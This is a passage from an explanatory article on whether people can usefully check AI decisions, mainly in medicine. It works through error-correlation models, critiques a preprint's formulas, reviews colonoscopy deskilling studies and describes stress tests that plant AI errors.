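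Suppose she keeps half of her right answers when the AI contradicts them. To be more accurate than the less accurate AI, she must then reject fewer than 13% of its correct answers when they disagree. For the more accurate AI, the limit is 1.2%. These limits correspond to a *d′* of about 1.1 and 2.3, while the ten experiments in *Beyond AI advice* imply a value of about 0.4.

A person can do well by always following an AI that is much more accurate than she is. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that this raises the question of why she should take part at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

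Severe errors can also justify reviewing every case. Suppose a reviewer has a *q* of 70%, keeps all her right answers when the AI disagrees, and never overturns a correct AI answer. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, reviewing them all is worthwhile if the average error does more than about 14 times as much harm as a review costs. If the AI is wrong on 1%, the average error must do more than about 143 times as much harm. A missed cancer could easily do that much harm, unlike a badly sorted holiday photograph.

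Averages can hide such errors. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how concerned they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. They performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages measure how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases, not how many patients the participants judged correctly.

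A more accurate AI can also change *q*, because its remaining errors may be easier or harder for people to catch than the ones it no longer makes. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a doctor working alone would catch 70 of them. A new version makes only ten of those errors. *q* falls from 70% to zero if she would have missed all ten, and rises to 100% if she would have caught them all. So a hospital can't assume its old value of *q* applies to the new version, even if its doctors haven't changed.

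### Why a less accurate partner can be more useful

The table of ceilings is based on assumed error correlations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated a related correlation from data. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 pictures. People and networks found different pictures hard. For some pictures, at least four of the five networks were right, but at most one of the six people who saw them was. For others, all six people were right and confident, but at most one network was right.

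In the researchers' model, each judge, whether a person or a network, gives every possible label a hidden score. The correct label tends to score higher, but random noise can give a wrong label the highest score. If two judges' noise is correlated, they tend to overrate the same wrong labels. A network provides a probability for every label, while a person gives only one label and a confidence rating. The model uses cases with known answers to infer the missing information, then calculates which label is most likely to be correct given both responses.

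The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These figures describe the hidden scores, so they can't replace ρ in the ceiling formula, because ρ describes how often two judges are wrong on the same cases.

If the correct label's score is on average *s* standard deviations above a wrong label's, and both judges have the same *s*, the model gives the pair a combined value of:

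s × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Suppose two judges choose between two labels, and each alone is right 80% of the time. Combining their scores optimally raises accuracy to 82% if the correlation between the scores is 0.7, to 84% if it is 0.4, and to 88% if it is zero. With the estimated correlations, a network that is right only 75% of the time would help a person as much as a second person who is right 80% of the time.

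Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person paired with a network outperforms both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This differs from comparing the pair with each partner working alone. They found complementarity in many combinations, but only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network in the comparison, didn't always work better than pairing two people.

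Confidence ratings helped settle disagreements. On the most distorted pictures, a method that used only the two answers was right 63.6% of the time, and one that also used both judges' confidence was right 72.2% of the time. The people never saw the networks' answers, so these results show what a good statistical method could achieve by combining separate judgments, not what people would do with advice. The networks were standard designs from the 2010s, and newer systems may share more or fewer of people's errors.

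The researchers conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of human judgment. A hospital could try to increase *q* in the same way, by giving doctors information the AI doesn't have, such as a physical examination or a patient's earlier scans. But the extra information won't help if it misleads doctors on the same cases the AI gets wrong.

### A claimed limit on human-AI teams

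In the preprint *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that there is an exact cutoff for the error correlation between a person and an AI. At or above it, no method that uses only their answers and confidence can outperform the better of the two. For equally accurate judges, they put the cutoff at roughly the judges' accuracy. For example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time would be unlikely to gain anything by combining their answers if their errors had a correlation of 0.80.

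The approximation holds only near 50% accuracy, as a footnote in the preprint acknowledges. For two judges with accuracy *a*, the preprint's fuller formula for the cutoff becomes:

a² / (1 − a)

The formula gives a cutoff of 0.5 when accuracy is 50%, as claimed, but 2.25 at 75% and 3.2 at 80%. A correlation can't exceed 1, so above about 62% accuracy the formula wouldn't rule out any pair. The preprint's claim that nearly perfect judges need an error correlation near zero also conflicts with both versions of the cutoff, which rise with accuracy.

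The claim also conflicts with the model used by Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally accurate judges who report their confidence precisely can gain from each other at any correlation below 1. For the two radiologists, the best method would still add about 0.3 percentage points, though that is too little to matter in most clinics.

A second formula in the preprint predicts how accurate the best team would be. When errors are independent, it is:

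better judge's accuracy + that judge's error rate × Φ(d / √2)

Here *d* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (taking the lower of the two judges' values), and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. If confidence carries no information, *d* is zero and Φ is one half. The formula then implies that two people who answer by tossing coins would be right 75% of the time as a team, which is impossible. A calculation elsewhere in the preprint correctly shows that a team ignoring confidence does no better than its members' average.

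The formula can also predict accuracy above the ceiling. If two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of cases, so no method of choosing between them can be right more than 96% of the time. In the preprint's model, unbiased judges with this accuracy have a *d* of about 1.68, and the formula predicts 97.7%.

Guo and colleagues report that their predictions closely matched the accuracy of teams they formed from existing data, including the pictures used by Steyvers and colleagues. Teams below the cutoff gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. This supports the idea that shared errors limit a team's gain. But predicted and actual team accuracy could match simply because both rise with the accuracy of the better member. Guo and colleagues leave the full derivations to an extended version of the preprint,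 which might resolve some of these problems. Until then, the cutoff is a poor basis for deciding whether a doctor can usefully check an AI.

### Do people keep the skill?

A person who could correct an AI today may lose that ability if she relies on it every day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

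The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

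The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it earlier in the study. The AI may not have made up for lost skill, or the patients may have been different.

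The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed. In a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. She also doubts that the result applies to American doctors, whose target detection rate is 35%.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

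| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the results for the experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in that phase.

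The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, an AI outage might do less damage than the Polish result implies, but a doctor who uses AI every day could still be bad at catching its errors.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily come from differences between individuals. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without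 AI didn't decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. Three years of ordinary practice could explain some of this. The trainees in He and colleagues' lung-scan experiment also kept a benefit after the AI was taken away, but over a much shorter period.

None of these colonoscopy studies measured *q*, because they counted growths in all patients, not only those with growths that the AI would miss. If the 21% relative fall in Poland applied equally to every kind of adenoma, a *q* of 70% would drop to about 55%. A large group's majority vote could then stay correct with at most about 9% followers, down from about 29%. But if doctors had stopped noticing only the growths that the AI reliably marks, *q* would not have changed.

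### Testing people with planted AI errors

An organisation can measure *q* with cases that have known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. People answer each case before and after seeing the AI's answer. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* proposes a "stress test" of this kind. Its main measures are people's accuracy before wrong advice, which is *q*, and their accuracy afterwards. The difference shows how much the advice lowered their accuracy.

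The paper calculates these measures from existing experiments:

| Task | Right before wrong advice (*q*) | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 47.3% | 45.7% |

In trip planning, people were already wrong on most of these cases before the advice, so the low accuracy of their final answers can't be blamed mainly on the AI. The AI did much more harm for art. People who did better after wrong advice tended to do worse after correct advice (a correlation of −0.42), so a test needs cases of both kinds.

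The stress test can also measure recovery. The paper reanalyses a chess experiment in which the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of 30 rounds. Participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the drop, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The later rates are 30% and 47% of the first, an average of about 38% over the last ten rounds. Participants' first choices, made before they saw the AI's advice, showed no comparable drop, so they still had the skill but were following bad advice. By the end, only 8% of those included in an analysis of individuals had recovered to at least 90% of their earlier level.

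These results come from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants, none of which used the full test. In the proposed test, researchers would choose the task, the AI failure and the measures in advance, then compare different ways of presenting AI advice under the same failure. Nobody has yet shown that a good score on such a test predicts how well people will correct a real AI failure at work.

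Invented errors can show how easily people follow bad advice, but a hospital needs its AI's real mistakes to measure *q*. It could use, for example, archived scans on which the AI missed a cancer that doctors later confirmed. These scans leave out cancers that nobody ever found, so the estimate of *q* could be too high.

Asking people for a first answer in the same session may make the estimate of their independent skill too low, because they may try less hard when they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. A separate session without AI would avoid this. Planting many errors in the AI's answers can also make people unusually suspicious, so most of the answers should be correct.

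To detect a fall in *q* from 70% to 55% with 80% power, a hospital would need about 160 judgments of AI errors before and 160 after. Ten doctors could each judge 16 scans that the AI got wrong per round, but the hospital would need more judgments if the doctors tended to fail on the same scans. If the AI were wrong on only one scan in ten, each doctor would have to judge at least 160 scans per round. Morey and colleagues, who run similar tests of people working with good, mediocre and poor AI predictions, acknowledge that this is slow and expensive compared with testing an AI alone.

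The hospital should also record which doctor caught which error, because an average score doesn't show whether the doctors all miss the same ones.
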